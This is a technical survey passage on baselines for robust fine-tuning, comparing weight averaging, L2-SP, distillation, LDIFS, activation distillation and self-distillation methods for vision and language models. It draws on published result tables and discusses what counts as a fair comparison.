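WiSE-FT's score on the OpenAI model rose from −18.1 to −1.6 when Hwang and colleagues tuned the averaging coefficient. They acknowledge that they chose the coefficient using the test results. The best value gave the pretrained weights a 90% share, and the score was still below zero, so averaging was mostly undoing the fine-tuning.

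### Whether small datasets cause the loss

Before Hwang and colleagues settled on small adaptation sets as a major cause of the collapse, they tested two other explanations.

The loss of OOD accuracy was not limited to training on drawings and cartoons. After fine-tuning on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which are ordinary photographs from a source that every model already knew, the OpenAI model still lost 31.0 points on ImageNet-R and 15.8 on ImageNet-V2, while the ImageNet-1K model gained 2.9 and 0.4. The loss also does not seem to come from web-trained models overfitting sooner, because the OpenAI model learned the new data more slowly than the others and its OOD accuracy dropped early in training.

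They then varied the number of images. CLIP collapsed on small subsets of the eight variants, as it had on a few images per ImageNet class. As the subsets grew, its OOD accuracy first collapsed and then recovered. The ImageNet-21K model lost much less OOD accuracy on small subsets, and the ImageNet-1K model improved.

These experiments show that dataset size matters under the conditions tested, but a small dataset alone isn't enough to cause a large drop in accuracy. With AdamW at the low learning rate, training on the same small datasets lowered the accuracy of the three zero-shot CLIP models by only 0.9 to 2.6 points. The recovery with more images has another possible explanation. If the first updates are too large and damage the model, a bigger dataset may help because ten epochs then contain more updates in which to recover. An experiment that varied the number of images but fixed the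 number of updates would separate the two explanations.

### Full ImageNet and unseen domains

The methods differ less with more adaptation data and a better fine-tuning run. *Lipsum-FT* (2024) compares L2-SP and output distillation, the idea behind LwF, on CLIP ViT-B/16. Each OOD column is an average over four test sets.

| Method | ImageNet ID (%) | ImageNet OOD (%) | DomainNet ID (%) | DomainNet OOD (%) |
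|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.2 | 59.3 | 82.5 | 58.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 82.8 | 57.1 | 88.5 | 54.7 |
| L2-SP | 82.9 | 57.3 | 88.6 | 55.4 |
| Output distillation | 83.1 | 59.6 | 88.6 | 56.3 |

L2-SP barely improved on full fine-tuning. Distillation (LwF) gained 2.5 points on the ImageNet shifts and 1.7 on DomainNet without losing ID accuracy. The order was reversed in ImageNet-RIB's OpenAI column, where the weight penalty did much better than distillation, although that penalty was EWC, not L2-SP. Distillation only matched the zero-shot model on the ImageNet shifts and was less accurate than it on DomainNet. It also fell well short of the 64.4% that WiSE-FT reaches on the same four ImageNet sets with a CLIP model of this size. L2-SP and LwF are therefore useful baselines, but not the hardest to beat.

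A frozen model can beat continual learning methods too. *A Simple Baseline that Questions the Use of Pretrained-Models in Continual Learning* (Janson, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compares them on CORe50, a set of 50 objects filmed in 11 settings. Models learned the objects in eight settings, one after another, and were tested in the other three, which makes the test OOD. All methods started from the same ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21K. EWC scored 74.8%, LwF 75.5%, and replay with 50 stored images per class 80.1%. The frozen baseline scored 83.2%. It averages the pretrained features of each object's training images and assigns a new image to the object with the nearest average, so it needs no gradient training.

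### Low forgetting without robustness

Continual learning papers usually measure forgetting as the drop in accuracy on an earlier task's test set. That test set comes from the same source as the earlier training data, so a small drop means that the model has kept its ID accuracy, but its OOD accuracy could still have fallen.

Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, found this in robotics. They used Pi0, a pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In each of four simulated suites, they fine-tuned it on a sequence of ten tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. After each task they stored 1,000 frames, and they drew half of every later batch from the stored frames. The replay covered the earlier fine-tuning tasks but not Pi0's pretraining data.

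Each OOD test changed one aspect of the scene or task: background, lighting, camera position, object layout, the robot's starting position, the wording of the instruction, or sensor noise. Forgetting was the success rate just after the model learned a task minus its average success rate on that task at later checkpoints, so a negative value means later training helped.

| Suite | ID success when learned | ID forgetting | OOD success when learned | OOD forgetting |
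|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.79 | 0.026 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Object | 0.91 | −0.005 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Goal | 0.72 | −0.017 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| LIBERO-10 | 0.56 | −0.036 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

ID success hardly changed, but most of the OOD success disappeared, often after only one or two more tasks. The smallest loss was 0.16 on LIBERO-10, but the model had succeeded in only 18% of the altered scenes when it first learned the tasks, so it lost nearly all of its OOD success there too.

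A likely reason is that the stored frames came only from unaltered scenes, so a model can keep the replay loss low by handling those frames well, however it performs on other scenes. But Ruiz and colleagues tested only one model with one replay setting and one random seed. They did not run a comparison without replay, so their results can't show whether replay slowed the loss of OOD accuracy, made no difference or contributed to it.

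They also asked whether the model had lost the information it needed in altered scenes or could no longer use it. To find out, they froze the model at each checkpoint and trained linear probes, simple regressions that predict a position from the model's internal features. One target was the position of the object to be moved and the other was the position of the robot's hand. They compared three probes:

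- A probe trained and tested on ordinary scenes shows how much position information the features normally contain.
- A probe trained on ordinary scenes and tested on altered ones shows whether the same readout still works.
- A probe trained and tested on altered scenes shows whether the information is there at all.

If altering the scenes had erased the information, both the transferred probe and the last probe would fail. If the features still contained it in a different arrangement, only the transferred probe would fail. The transferred probe was the worst of the three in 92.9% of cases for the object and 96.6% for the hand. Its median R² for the object was −1.32 on the features that combine vision and language, where always guessing the average position scores 0. Probes trained on altered scenes recovered much of the accuracy, but usually not all of it.

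This fits misalignment better than a complete loss of information. It resembles the two-dimensional example of Kumar and colleagues, in which a new head would repair the error, more than the damage that Tan and colleagues found in CLIP's features. But the hand is a weak test because Pi0 receives the robot's own position as an input. The transferred probe also did worst at nearly all checkpoints, probably including those where the model had just learned a task and still succeeded in many altered scenes. The probes show how the features differ between ordinary and altered scenes, but not that a growing misalignment caused the later failures.

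Continual learning benchmarks often split ImageNet-R or ImageNet-A into groups of classes and train on them, so the reported accuracy is ID, and low forgetting does not show robustness. *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) reports both ID and OOD accuracy for a method that trains a model to rely on visual features such as a curved beak. A vision transformer that learned ImageNet-A in ten tasks reached 71.1% accuracy, with 1.5 points of forgetting. In a separate OOD test, a transformer fine-tuned on 2,500 ordinary ImageNet photographs scored 30.8% on ImageNet-A. This second model had different pretraining and never went through the task sequence.

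### Conditions for a fair comparison

L2-SP and LwF are fair baselines for almost any fine-tuning method, since they need the same data and about the same effort. EWC is fair if suitable images are available to compute the Fisher values. Replaying pretraining data gives a method extra information, so any improvement over full fine-tuning may come from that data alone. Replay is a necessary baseline when the new method also trains on pretraining data, and both methods should then get the same examples.

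The penalty strength, α, needs to be chosen as carefully as the learning rate. With α at zero, L2-SP is ordinary fine-tuning apart from the weight decay on its head. With a very large α, the encoder stays at its pretrained weights and only the head learns, as in linear probing. Other values fall between these two baselines, so an experimenter can make L2-SP look robust or accurate by choosing α. Sweeping α and comparing methods at equal ID accuracy avoids this, as with the coefficient in weight averaging. The ID accuracy has to be measured on held-out images, which the main ImageNet-RIB results lack.

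Each method also needs its own learning rate and stopping point, chosen on ID data, and a version with weight averaging. The final model and the original model should then be evaluated on the same OOD tests. When a model is trained on a sequence of tasks, running those tests after every task is also worthwhile, because Pi0's OOD success had often collapsed long before the sequence ended.

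## Activation distillation as a baseline

LwF keeps a model's predictions close to those of its earlier version. Activation distillation applies the same idea to the numbers inside the network. It goes back to FitNets, a 2015 method by Romero and colleagues, in which a student network learns from a teacher's intermediate layers as well as from its outputs. The experimenter runs each input through both networks and adds a penalty to the ordinary task loss:

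L = L_task + λ · (1/N) Σᵢ ‖W h_S(xᵢ) − h_T(xᵢ)‖².

Here h_S(xᵢ) and h_T(xᵢ) are the student's and teacher's activations for input xᵢ, N is the number of inputs, and λ is the strength of the penalty. W is an optional matrix that converts the student's activations to the teacher's width. The teacher's weights stay fixed.

The effect of the distillation penalty depends on the teacher. If the teacher is the student's own pretrained version (a self-teacher), the penalty starts at zero and can only preserve existing features by limiting how far the student moves from them. A gain then suggests that the pretrained features were worth keeping. If the teacher is another model, the penalty is positive from the start and pulls the student towards features it never had, so a gain may mean that the teacher's features were better.

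### Settings that change the result

The details vary between studies. *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues, 2023) uses a self-teacher to limit forgetting in CLIP. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) transfers features between language models that differ only in their random seed. *Recursive CLIP* (Mazurek, Presta and Byra, 2026) trains small CLIP models to copy a stronger one.

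| Study | Teacher | Layers matched | Inputs | Strength λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mukhoti and colleagues | Self | Five points in the image encoder | Adaptation images | 10 |
| Yang and Park (small models) | Another seed | Fifth of six layers | Pretraining text, then fine-tuning data | 2 |
| Mazurek and colleagues | Stronger CLIP model | All twelve layers of the image encoder | Captioned web images | 1 or 2,000 |

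The strengths (λ) are not comparable across studies because each study scales the distance differently. Mukhoti and colleagues scale each layer's activations to length 1 before comparing them, while Mazurek and colleagues average raw differences over every layer, position and dimension, which gives much smaller numbers. An experimenter who reuses a published λ must also use that paper's scaling or search for a new value.

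The projection W is necessary only when the two networks have different widths, and none of these studies needed it. A learned W also loosens the constraint, because it can translate between networks that store the same information along different directions. Without W, the student has to match the teacher's directions. With a self-teacher it's therefore simplest to leave W out, since otherwise the features could drift as long as a linear map could still recover the old ones.

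The choice of distillation inputs affects how fair the comparison with other methods is. Every method has access to the adaptation data, but distilling on pretraining data gives the student extra information, as replay does. A self-teacher penalty has an effect only if it is applied during fine-tuning. With another teacher, the experimenter can distil before fine-tuning and then choose whether to keep the penalty.

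### A self-teacher against forgetting

Mukhoti and colleagues call their method LDIFS, for "ℓ2 distance in feature space". They had noticed that L2-SP, which penalises changes in the weights, forgot less than other fine-tuning methods. But very different weights can compute nearly the same outputs, so they penalised changes in the features instead:

L = L_CE + λ · (1/N) Σᵢ ‖Φ_θ(xᵢ) − Φ_θ₀(xᵢ)‖².

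L_CE is the ordinary classification loss, θ are the current weights and θ₀ are the pretrained weights. For CLIP ViT-B/32, Φ is built from the activations at five points in the image encoder. The activations at each point consist of 768 numbers for each of 50 positions, or 38,400 numbers in total. Each of these five sets is scaled to length 1, and then they are joined into one vector of 192,000 numbers.

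Because of the scaling, the squared distance at each point is 2 − 2c, where c is the cosine similarity between the old and new activations. For example, if c fell to 0.98 at all five points, the squared distances would sum to 0.2, and with λ = 10 the penalty would add 2 to the loss.

To measure forgetting, they fine-tuned CLIP on one dataset, froze it, and trained a new head for each of several other datasets. They then compared each head's accuracy with that of a head trained on the original CLIP features. A negative difference means the features became less useful for the other task. These are the results after fine-tuning on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes.

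| Method | Accuracy on EuroSAT (%) | Mean change on eight other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| FLYP | 98.65 | −6.70 |
| Full fine-tuning from the zero-shot head | 98.76 | −5.72 |
| LP-FT | 98.87 | −3.75 |
| L2-SP, zero-shot head | 98.46 | −2.58 |
| L2-SP, probed head | 98.20 | −0.85 |
| LDIFS, zero-shot head | 98.54 | +0.92 |
| LDIFS, probed head | 98.22 | +1.32 |

LDIFS slightly improved the features for other tasks, with the largest gain in reading house numbers in SVHN (+3.03 points). A model used as its own teacher adds no new information, so this improvement presumably came from the satellite images.

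EuroSAT is a favourable case for LDIFS in the comparison with L2-SP. Over all ten adaptation datasets, the mean change was +0.9 points for LDIFS, +0.3 for L2-SP and −2.6 for LP-FT, all with a probed head. LDIFS was also about 1 point more accurate than L2-SP on the adaptation tasks. However, Mukhoti and colleagues describe a search over seven strengths for LDIFS but no search for L2-SP, so part of this small lead may come from tuning.

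Averaging the weights of each EuroSAT model with those of the pretrained model further narrowed the gap between LDIFS and LP-FT, from 5.3 points to 2.7. The mean change on five other tasks improved from −4.1 to −0.8 for LP-FT and from +1.2 to +2.0 for LDIFS.

### Why several layers beat the last one

Penalising only the last layer preserved much less in the EuroSAT experiment. Mukhoti and colleagues found that the distance across all five points stayed high, so the earlier layers were still changing. A likely reason is that the penalty constrains only the last layer's output for satellite images. The earlier layers can change as long as they still produce that output, but those changes may alter the output for pictures of cars or digits.

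A comparison with LFL, an older continual learning method that matches last-layer features, supports the same conclusion. Mukhoti and colleagues trained models on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and the satellite scenes of RESISC45 in turn. They compared each final model with the best earlier model in its sequence on six other datasets. Mean accuracy was 3.8 points lower with LFL and 4.2 points lower with LwF, but 0.1 points higher with LDIFS.

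These figures measure forgetting on other tasks, not OOD accuracy on the same task. The forgetting test trains a new head on labelled images of the other task, whereas an OOD test keeps the adapted head. A model can therefore retain good features for traffic signs and still mislabel sketches of the classes it was trained on. The advantage of using several layers may not carry over to OOD accuracy, since the plain feature penalty in the SAE-FT comparison acts only on the final image vectors and did well on the ImageNet shifts.

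### LDIFS under distribution shift

Yuan and colleagues did measure OOD accuracy on the same task. They fine-tuned four CLIP models on ImageNet with LDIFS, L2-SP and their own method, function-space regularization. The table gives mean accuracy (%) on ImageNet-V2, -R, -Sketch and -A.

| CLIP model | Zero-shot | Full fine-tuning | L2-SP | LDIFS | Function-space regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
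| ViT-L/14 | 72.0 | 67.4 | 70.5 | 73.1 | 74.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 59.4 | 54.1 | 62.4 | 60.4 | 63.0 |
| ViT-B/32 | 49.8 | 45.4 | 47.5 | 50.1 | 52.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 43.6 | 41.6 | 42.4 | 41.7 | 46.3 |

On the three vision transformers, LDIFS beat full fine-tuning by about 5 to 6 points and scored slightly above the untouched model. On the ResNet-50, a convolutional network, it gained only 0.1 points. L2-SP scored high on ViT-B/16, but its ID accuracy was 75.5%, compared with 81.4% for LDIFS.

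By limiting changes to the features, the LDIFS penalty prevented much of the accuracy loss from fine-tuning on some test sets but also some of the gain on others. On ViT-B/32, LDIFS scored 32.8% on ImageNet-A, where full fine-tuning lowered accuracy to 20.3%. On ImageNet-V2, where fine-tuning helps, LDIFS scored 61.7% and full fine-tuning 64.5%.

LDIFS is still a weaker baseline than WiSE-FT. With a ViT-B/16, WiSE-FT scores 4 points higher on the same four sets, and its ID accuracy is about the same.

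It also helps less when the pretrained features are weak. On FMoW's satellite images, LDIFS was 0.1 to 0.8 points less accurate OOD than full fine-tuning with ViT-L/14, ViT-B/16 and the ResNet-50. On iWildCam, it raised ViT-B/16's OOD F1 score from 22.3 to 34.4, but the fine-tuning baseline was probably weak, since Goyal and colleagues reached 35.0 with full fine-tuning of the same kind of model. On the larger ViT-L/14, LDIFS lowered the score from 45.4 to 39.8.

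Function-space regularization beat LDIFS on all four models in the ImageNet experiment. It compares what the models output instead of their intermediate features, and it does so on altered images. For each training image x, Yuan and colleagues create a randomly distorted copy x̃ as a stand-in for OOD data, then minimise

L_CE + λ₁ · mean |f_θ(x̃) − f₀(x̃)|² + λ₂ · mean KL(f_θ(x) ‖ f_θ(x̃)).

f₀ is the pretrained model and f_θ the model in training. The first penalty is output distillation from a self-teacher. The second uses no teacher, and asks the new model to give similar predictions for an image and its distorted copy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far two sets of probabilities differ.

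On ViT-B/32, the second penalty alone raised OOD accuracy from 45.4% to 48.5%, and both together raised it to 52.2%. Part of the lead over LDIFS therefore comes from training for consistency, which is unrelated to preserving the old model. The rest could come from matching outputs or from using distorted images, because the comparison changes both. Running LDIFS on the distorted images would separate these two effects.

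### A teacher with different features

If one model's pretrained features don't suit a task, another's might, even when the two models look equally good. Zhang and Bottou (2023), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, trained several ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed. They joined the features of four networks and trained a single head on top. This raised accuracy from 75.6% to 78.2% on ImageNet and from 37.9% to 46.6% on iNaturalist, a harder set of plants and animals. Training the same four-part network in a single run gave only 41.9% on iNaturalist. Separate runs evidently learn different features, and combining them helps more on a new task than on the original one.

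Yang and Park studied the consequences for fine-tuning in a small artificial world of 5,175 cities. They trained 278 small transformers on statements about the cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a code, without its coordinates, so the models had to infer a map. The models differed only in their seed, which set the initial weights and data order.

They then fine-tuned each model on a new task, finding the angle between the line joining the first two of four given cities and the line joining the last two. An answer within 10 degrees counted as correct. In each training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The OOD test mixed cities from both groups.

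OOD accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, although the final pretraining losses were all within a 5% band. A model that always gave the most common angle would score 0.10. Yang and Park counted only scores above 0.205 as generalisation, and 216 of the 278 models fell short of that. The median ID accuracy was 0.89, so ID accuracy was little help in identifying these models. In a random sample of 43 models, each fine-tuned ten times, the pretraining seed explained 74% of the variation in OOD accuracy.

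Each score is the highest OOD accuracy reached at any point in fine-tuning, so it is better than a user without OOD data could expect. Still, the spread is another reason to start every method from the same checkpoint.

A model's internal map seems to account for much of this luck. In a separate version of the experiment, Yang and Park fed the true coordinates into the network throughout training, and OOD accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.90. With shuffled coordinates, accuracy stayed at 0.17.

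### Copying activations and copying outputs

They next tried to transfer a good model's map to two poor models. They first continued pretraining each poor model on ordinary text, with a penalty that pulled its fifth-layer activations towards those of the good model (the teacher). They then fine-tuned each poor model on the angle task with the penalty still on. For comparison, they replaced the activation penalty with output distillation from the same teacher on the same text.

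| Procedure | OOD accuracy, model A | OOD accuracy, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Output distillation | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Output distillation, five times the weight | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Activation distillation, then plain fine-tuning | 0.20, falling to 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Activation distillation, then a self-teacher penalty | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Activation distillation, same teacher throughout | 0.28 | 0.27 |

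Activation distillation raised both models well above the floor, but output distillation did not. Output distillation did bring the models' predictions closer to the teacher's, cutting the KL divergence from 0.06 to 0.03 for model A and from 0.10 to 0.02 for model B. But all the models already predicted the pretraining text in much the same way, so the teacher's predictions contained little information about its map.

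Most of the benefit also disappeared when Yang and Park removed the penalty for the fine-tuning stage. This evidence is weaker than the main result, because the figures for the partial procedures come from single runs, while the figure for the full procedure is a mean of four. Even the full procedure recovered only part of the teacher's advantage, as the teacher had scored at least 0.40.

In a further experiment, Yang and Park pretrained some models on text that never related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere. All 30 fine-tuning runs from these models scored 0.20 or less. Adding the missing relations after pretraining did not help, since none of 25 such runs passed the threshold. Distilling activations from a teacher trained on mixed text raised one of these models from 0.08 to 0.32, whereas output distillation left it at 0.08. Activation distillation thus gave the student information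 from data missing from its own training, and tuning a baseline without that teacher cannot supply this information.

### The same test in Pythia

Yang and Park repeated the comparison with Pythia, a family of small public language models. The 160-million- and 410-million-parameter versions each come in ten runs that differ only in their seed. The fine-tuning text said which city each of 400 fictional people lived in and which country each city was in. It also included questions about which country 240 of those people lived in. The OOD test used the same question for the other 160, so a model had to combine two facts it had learned separately.

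Each poor model learned from stronger seeds, and the control used the poor model's own pretrained activations as the target. The 410-million-parameter rows are for two teachers at a penalty strength of 0.1.

| Student and layer | Plain fine-tuning | Self-teacher | Stronger teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M, layer 10 of 12 | 0.222 | 0.256 | 0.403 |
| 410M, first student, layer 22 of 24 | 0.278 | 0.417 | 0.494 and 0.562 |
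| 410M, second student, layer 22 of 24 | 0.370 | 0.361 | 0.542 and 0.497 |
| 410M, second student, layer 16 of 24 | 0.370 | 0.467 | 0.455 and 0.445 |

For the first 410M student, the self-teacher accounted for between half and two thirds of the gain over plain fine-tuning, so a comparison without it would overstate the stronger teacher's contribution. For the second student, the whole gain came from the other models at layer 22 and from the self-teacher at layer 16.

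Whether activation distillation beat the self-teacher depended on layer depth and penalty strength. An early trial at layers 8 and 12 with strengths of 0.5 and 2.0 never beat the self-teacher, so Yang and Park tried deeper layers and weaker penalties. They judged these settings by OOD accuracy, again taking the best score at any checkpoint, so the absolute figures are probably optimistic. The margin over the self-teacher is more trustworthy because the distilled and self-teacher runs used the same layers and strengths. At layers 20 and 22, every distilled run beat every self-teacher run in 22 of 24 combinations of teacher, student, layer and strength.

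### When the student cannot copy the teacher

Activation distillation can also fail because of the student's architecture. Mazurek and colleagues trained two CLIP students from scratch, with a stronger CLIP model as the teacher. One student's image encoder had the usual twelve distinct layers, while the other's applied a single layer twelve times, which saves memory. They added one distillation loss at a time to CLIP's ordinary training loss and measured zero-shot accuracy in percent.

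| What the student matches | Usual student, ImageNet | Usual student, ImageNet-R | One-layer student, ImageNet | One-layer student, ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final image and text vectors | 37.0 | 46.3 | 28.2 | 29.2 |
| Activations in all twelve layers | 31.0 | 47.5 | 15.5 | 17.0 |
| Similarities between images and texts | 26.2 | 28.8 | 22.4 | 22.6 |
| The teacher's vector for the paired image or text | 19.3 | 22.3 | 18.4 | 19.6 |

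On ImageNet, matching activations in all layers was the second-best loss for the usual student but the worst for the one-layer student. The one-layer student probably does badly with this loss because it has to reproduce twelve different teacher layers with a single set of weights.

Raising the penalty strength from 1 to 2,000 improved the usual student from 20.4% to 31.0% on ImageNet but left the one-layer student at about 15.5%, so a badly chosen strength doesn't explain the failure, at least within the range tested. The usual student's improvement shows how easily an undertuned penalty can make activation distillation look weak, and two strengths are too few to show how good the method could be.

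Each result comes from one seed, so small differences mean little. Mazurek and colleagues suggest that intermediate layers may transfer robustness, because matching them gave the usual student its best score on ImageNet-R. But that score was only 1.2 points higher than with matching the final vectors, and matching intermediate layers scored 5.2 points lower than matching the final vectors on ImageNet-V2 and 4.0 lower on ImageNet-Sketch.

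Matching the final vectors beat matching every layer on ImageNet with both students, the opposite of what Mukhoti and colleagues found. But LDIFS has a different purpose, which is to keep a pretrained network in a state it has already reached, and every layer can do that. A new student has to learn how to produce the teacher's outputs, and copying each intermediate step may not help.

### Four controls

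For a new method that adapts one pretrained model, the natural baseline is a self-teacher on the adaptation data, because it uses only what the new method already has. Using another model as the teacher is a fair baseline only if the new method also has access to that model. A claim that a teacher's features improved OOD accuracy needs four controls.

Using a model as its own teacher, with the same layers, strength and schedule, shows how much of the gain comes from restricting change. In the artificial world, this left both poor models at floor accuracy, so restriction alone could not explain their improvement. A fixed target can be too strict. For two good models in that world, pulling activations towards the original state throughout training gave final OOD accuracies of 0.17 to 0.28, compared with 0.25 to 0.27 for plain fine-tuning and 0.31 to 0.35 for resetting the target to the current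 model at intervals.

Output distillation from the same teacher tests whether the activations were necessary. The experimenter should tune its strength separately and report how closely the student matched the teacher's outputs, because otherwise a failure could mean that the distillation had not worked. In Pythia, the student's next-token predictions matched the teacher's 92% to 96% of the time, yet its OOD accuracy stayed close to that of plain fine-tuning.

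Distilling from a different teacher of the same size tests whether the particular features matter. Yang and Park distilled each of 274 models into the same poor student, whose own score was 0.07. Every teacher raised the student's score, so beating plain fine-tuning with a single teacher is weak evidence that its particular features matter. But better teachers helped more. The correlation between the student's score and the teacher's was 0.70, where the teacher's score is its OOD accuracy after fine-tuning with a self-teacher penalty. In a smaller test with 29 teachers, the teacher's accuracy after plain fine-tuning did not identify the good ones (the correlation was −0.21). Models with high ID accuracy under the self-teacher penalty usually generalised, so an experimenter can look for a good teacher without OOD data.

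The baseline needs equal extra training because the first stage of distillation gives the student more steps on pretraining data. Yang and Park continued pretraining one poor model for the same number of steps without a teacher, and it reached 0.10, compared with 0.28 after distillation. This control, a single run on one model, is the weakest of their four, though the gap is large. The teacher also adds a forward pass to every training step, so a comparison at equal compute would give the baseline more steps than the distilled model.

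## Baselines for language models

The experiments so far mostly used classifiers. A language model instead generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and adaptation normally keeps the pretrained output layer. There is no new head to train first, so linear probing and LP-FT are not standard baselines here. The unadapted model is a stronger baseline than it is for classifiers, because a user can put examples or documents in its prompt without changing any weights.

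Out-of-distribution (OOD) text can differ from the adaptation data in topic, answer format or difficulty. Researchers sometimes also call text from a different task OOD, but scores on unrelated tasks measure forgetting rather than OOD accuracy.

The ordinary method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains on demonstrations, i.e. questions paired with good answers. For a question x and a demonstration y, it minimises

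−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y_{<t}),

where p is the probability that the model gives to token yₜ after the question and the earlier tokens of the demonstration. SFT can change all the weights or use LoRA. Weight averaging and the penalties from continual learning still apply too, but a comparison also needs some new baselines.

| Baseline | What beating it shows |
|---|---|
| Untouched model with examples or documents in the prompt | Training was worth the trouble |
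| SFT with all weights, and SFT with LoRA | The method improves on both ordinary ways of training |
| SFT with general or earlier data mixed in | Rehearsing old abilities is not enough |
| Self-distillation | Learning from the model's own predictions is not enough |
| Reinforcement learning on the same problems | Learning from the model's own attempts is not enough |

### Distillation into smaller models

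Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, trained two small student models to match the predictions of larger teacher models on four language tasks. One was a DeBERTa model with 71 million parameters and the other was a Qwen model with 494 million. Each task had one in-distribution test set and two out-of-distribution test sets.

Their method, invariance-weighted distillation (IWD), uses GPT-4.1-mini to write five paraphrases of each training text. The teacher makes predictions on all six versions, and D is the average difference between pairs of these predictions. Each text gets the weight exp(−D/τ). With τ = 1, a text with D = 0.5 counts 61% as much as one for which the teacher makes the same prediction on every version. The student therefore learns less from the teacher on texts where rewording changes the teacher's predictions.

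The most informative baseline is ordinary distillation on the same paraphrases without the weights. The scores are means over both student models and both out-of-distribution sets.

| Task | Ordinary distillation | Distillation on paraphrases | IWD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence implies another (accuracy) | 65.1 | 67.7 | 69.5 |
| Finding answers in a text (F1) | 31.3 | 45.7 | 46.2 |
| Finding names in a text (F1) | 52.3 | 51.7 | 52.8 |
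| Positive or negative opinion (accuracy) | 84.5 | 81.8 | 85.1 |

In question answering, the paraphrases account for nearly all of the 15-point gain. On the other tasks, the weights add 1 to 3 points, partly by reversing losses that the paraphrases caused.

The gain in question answering also came with a large drop on the ID test set, SQuAD-v2, where average F1 fell from 73.1 with ordinary distillation to 50.1 with IWD. Kannangara and Dutta suspect that the paraphrases moved the training data away from the original distribution. The students may also have stopped leaving questions unanswered, which would lower F1 because about half of SQuAD-v2's test questions have no answer in the text.

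The main comparison has no student trained on the labels alone, so it doesn't show how much of the students' robustness came from their teachers and how much they would have learned anyway. The amount of data also matters. With IWD, DeBERTa's accuracy on HANS, a test of whether models rely on shared words, rose from 52.0% with 5,000 training examples to 68.2% with 50,000. This 16.2-point gain is larger than IWD's 9.1-point margin over ordinary distillation on the same test.

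### Self-distillation from demonstrations

A self-teacher in the earlier experiments could only preserve what the model already had, but a language model can also teach itself something new if the teacher's prompt contains extra information. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduced SDFT, in which the student generates an answer from the question alone. The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the same model with a demonstration in its prompt. Training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's at each point in the student's answer. SDFT is therefore on-policy, meaning that the model trains on text it currently generates.

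Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, keep this teacher but replace the student's answer with the demonstration. Their method, gold-conditioned distillation (GCD), minimises

(1/T) Σₜ KL( q(· | x, y, y_{<t}) ‖ p(· | x, y_{<t}) ),

where q is the teacher, p the student and T the length of the demonstration. SFT treats every token except the demonstrated one as wrong, whereas the teacher leaves some probability for alternatives, such as "mass" where the demonstration has "weight". At positions where the teacher was unsure, the untouched model gave the demonstrated token a probability of 0.10. SFT raised this to 0.94 and GCD to 0.86.

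The table gives mean accuracy (%) on new questions after training on tool use, chemistry, physics and biology.

| Model | Untouched | SFT | SDFT | GCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 46.6 | 68.9 | 63.7 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 53.9 | 71.9 | 63.5 | 73.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.0 | 70.5 | 41.4 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 58.5 | 71.2 | 69.0 | 72.6 |

GCD beat SFT by less than 2 points on every model. After SDFT training on ToolUse, a test of choosing the right software tool, the Llama model's ToolUse accuracy fell from 52.6% to 35.1%, while its average on general benchmarks stayed at 66.0%. The drop is obvious when the trained model is compared with the untouched baseline, but general benchmarks alone would not have shown it.

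Zhu and colleagues also tested two simpler explanations for GCD's gain. SFT with a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions was no better than plain SFT at learning recent news, and strong penalties made it much worse. Label smoothing, which gives every token in the vocabulary a small equal share of the target probability, improved ToolUse accuracy by at most about 3 points. GCD improved it by 5.5, so it seems to matter which alternative tokens get probability. But ToolUse has only 97 test questions, so 5.5 points is about five questions. Zhu and colleagues tried several learning rates for SDFT on the news task but don't report a similar search for SFT. They used full fine-tuning on the two smaller models and LoRA on the two larger ones, so their results can't show whether full fine-tuning or LoRA is the stronger baseline.

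Shenfeld and colleagues report a far better result for SDFT on OOD questions. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct about natural disasters of 2025 from Wikipedia articles. The ID questions were directly about the articles' contents, while the OOD questions involved using the same facts indirectly, for example to identify which countries needed humanitarian aid that year.

| Method | Direct questions (%) | Indirect questions, OOD (%) |
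|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 0 | 0 |
| Untouched model with the correct article in the prompt | 91 | 100 |
| Further pretraining on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| SDFT | 89 | 98 |

SDFT beat SFT by 18 points in out-of-distribution accuracy, but the model without fine-tuning did slightly better than SDFT when its prompt included the relevant article. This prompting baseline had an unrealistic advantage because the experimenters always supplied the correct article. Still, the comparison shows that SDFT's achievement was storing the facts in the weights, since it did not answer better than a model that could look them up.

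A prompt can also reveal too much about the answer. On ToolUse, the original model's accuracy rose from 42% to 100% when its prompt contained a demonstration for the same question it had to answer. This shows that the teacher is good, but a fair prompting baseline would use demonstrations for other questions from the training set.

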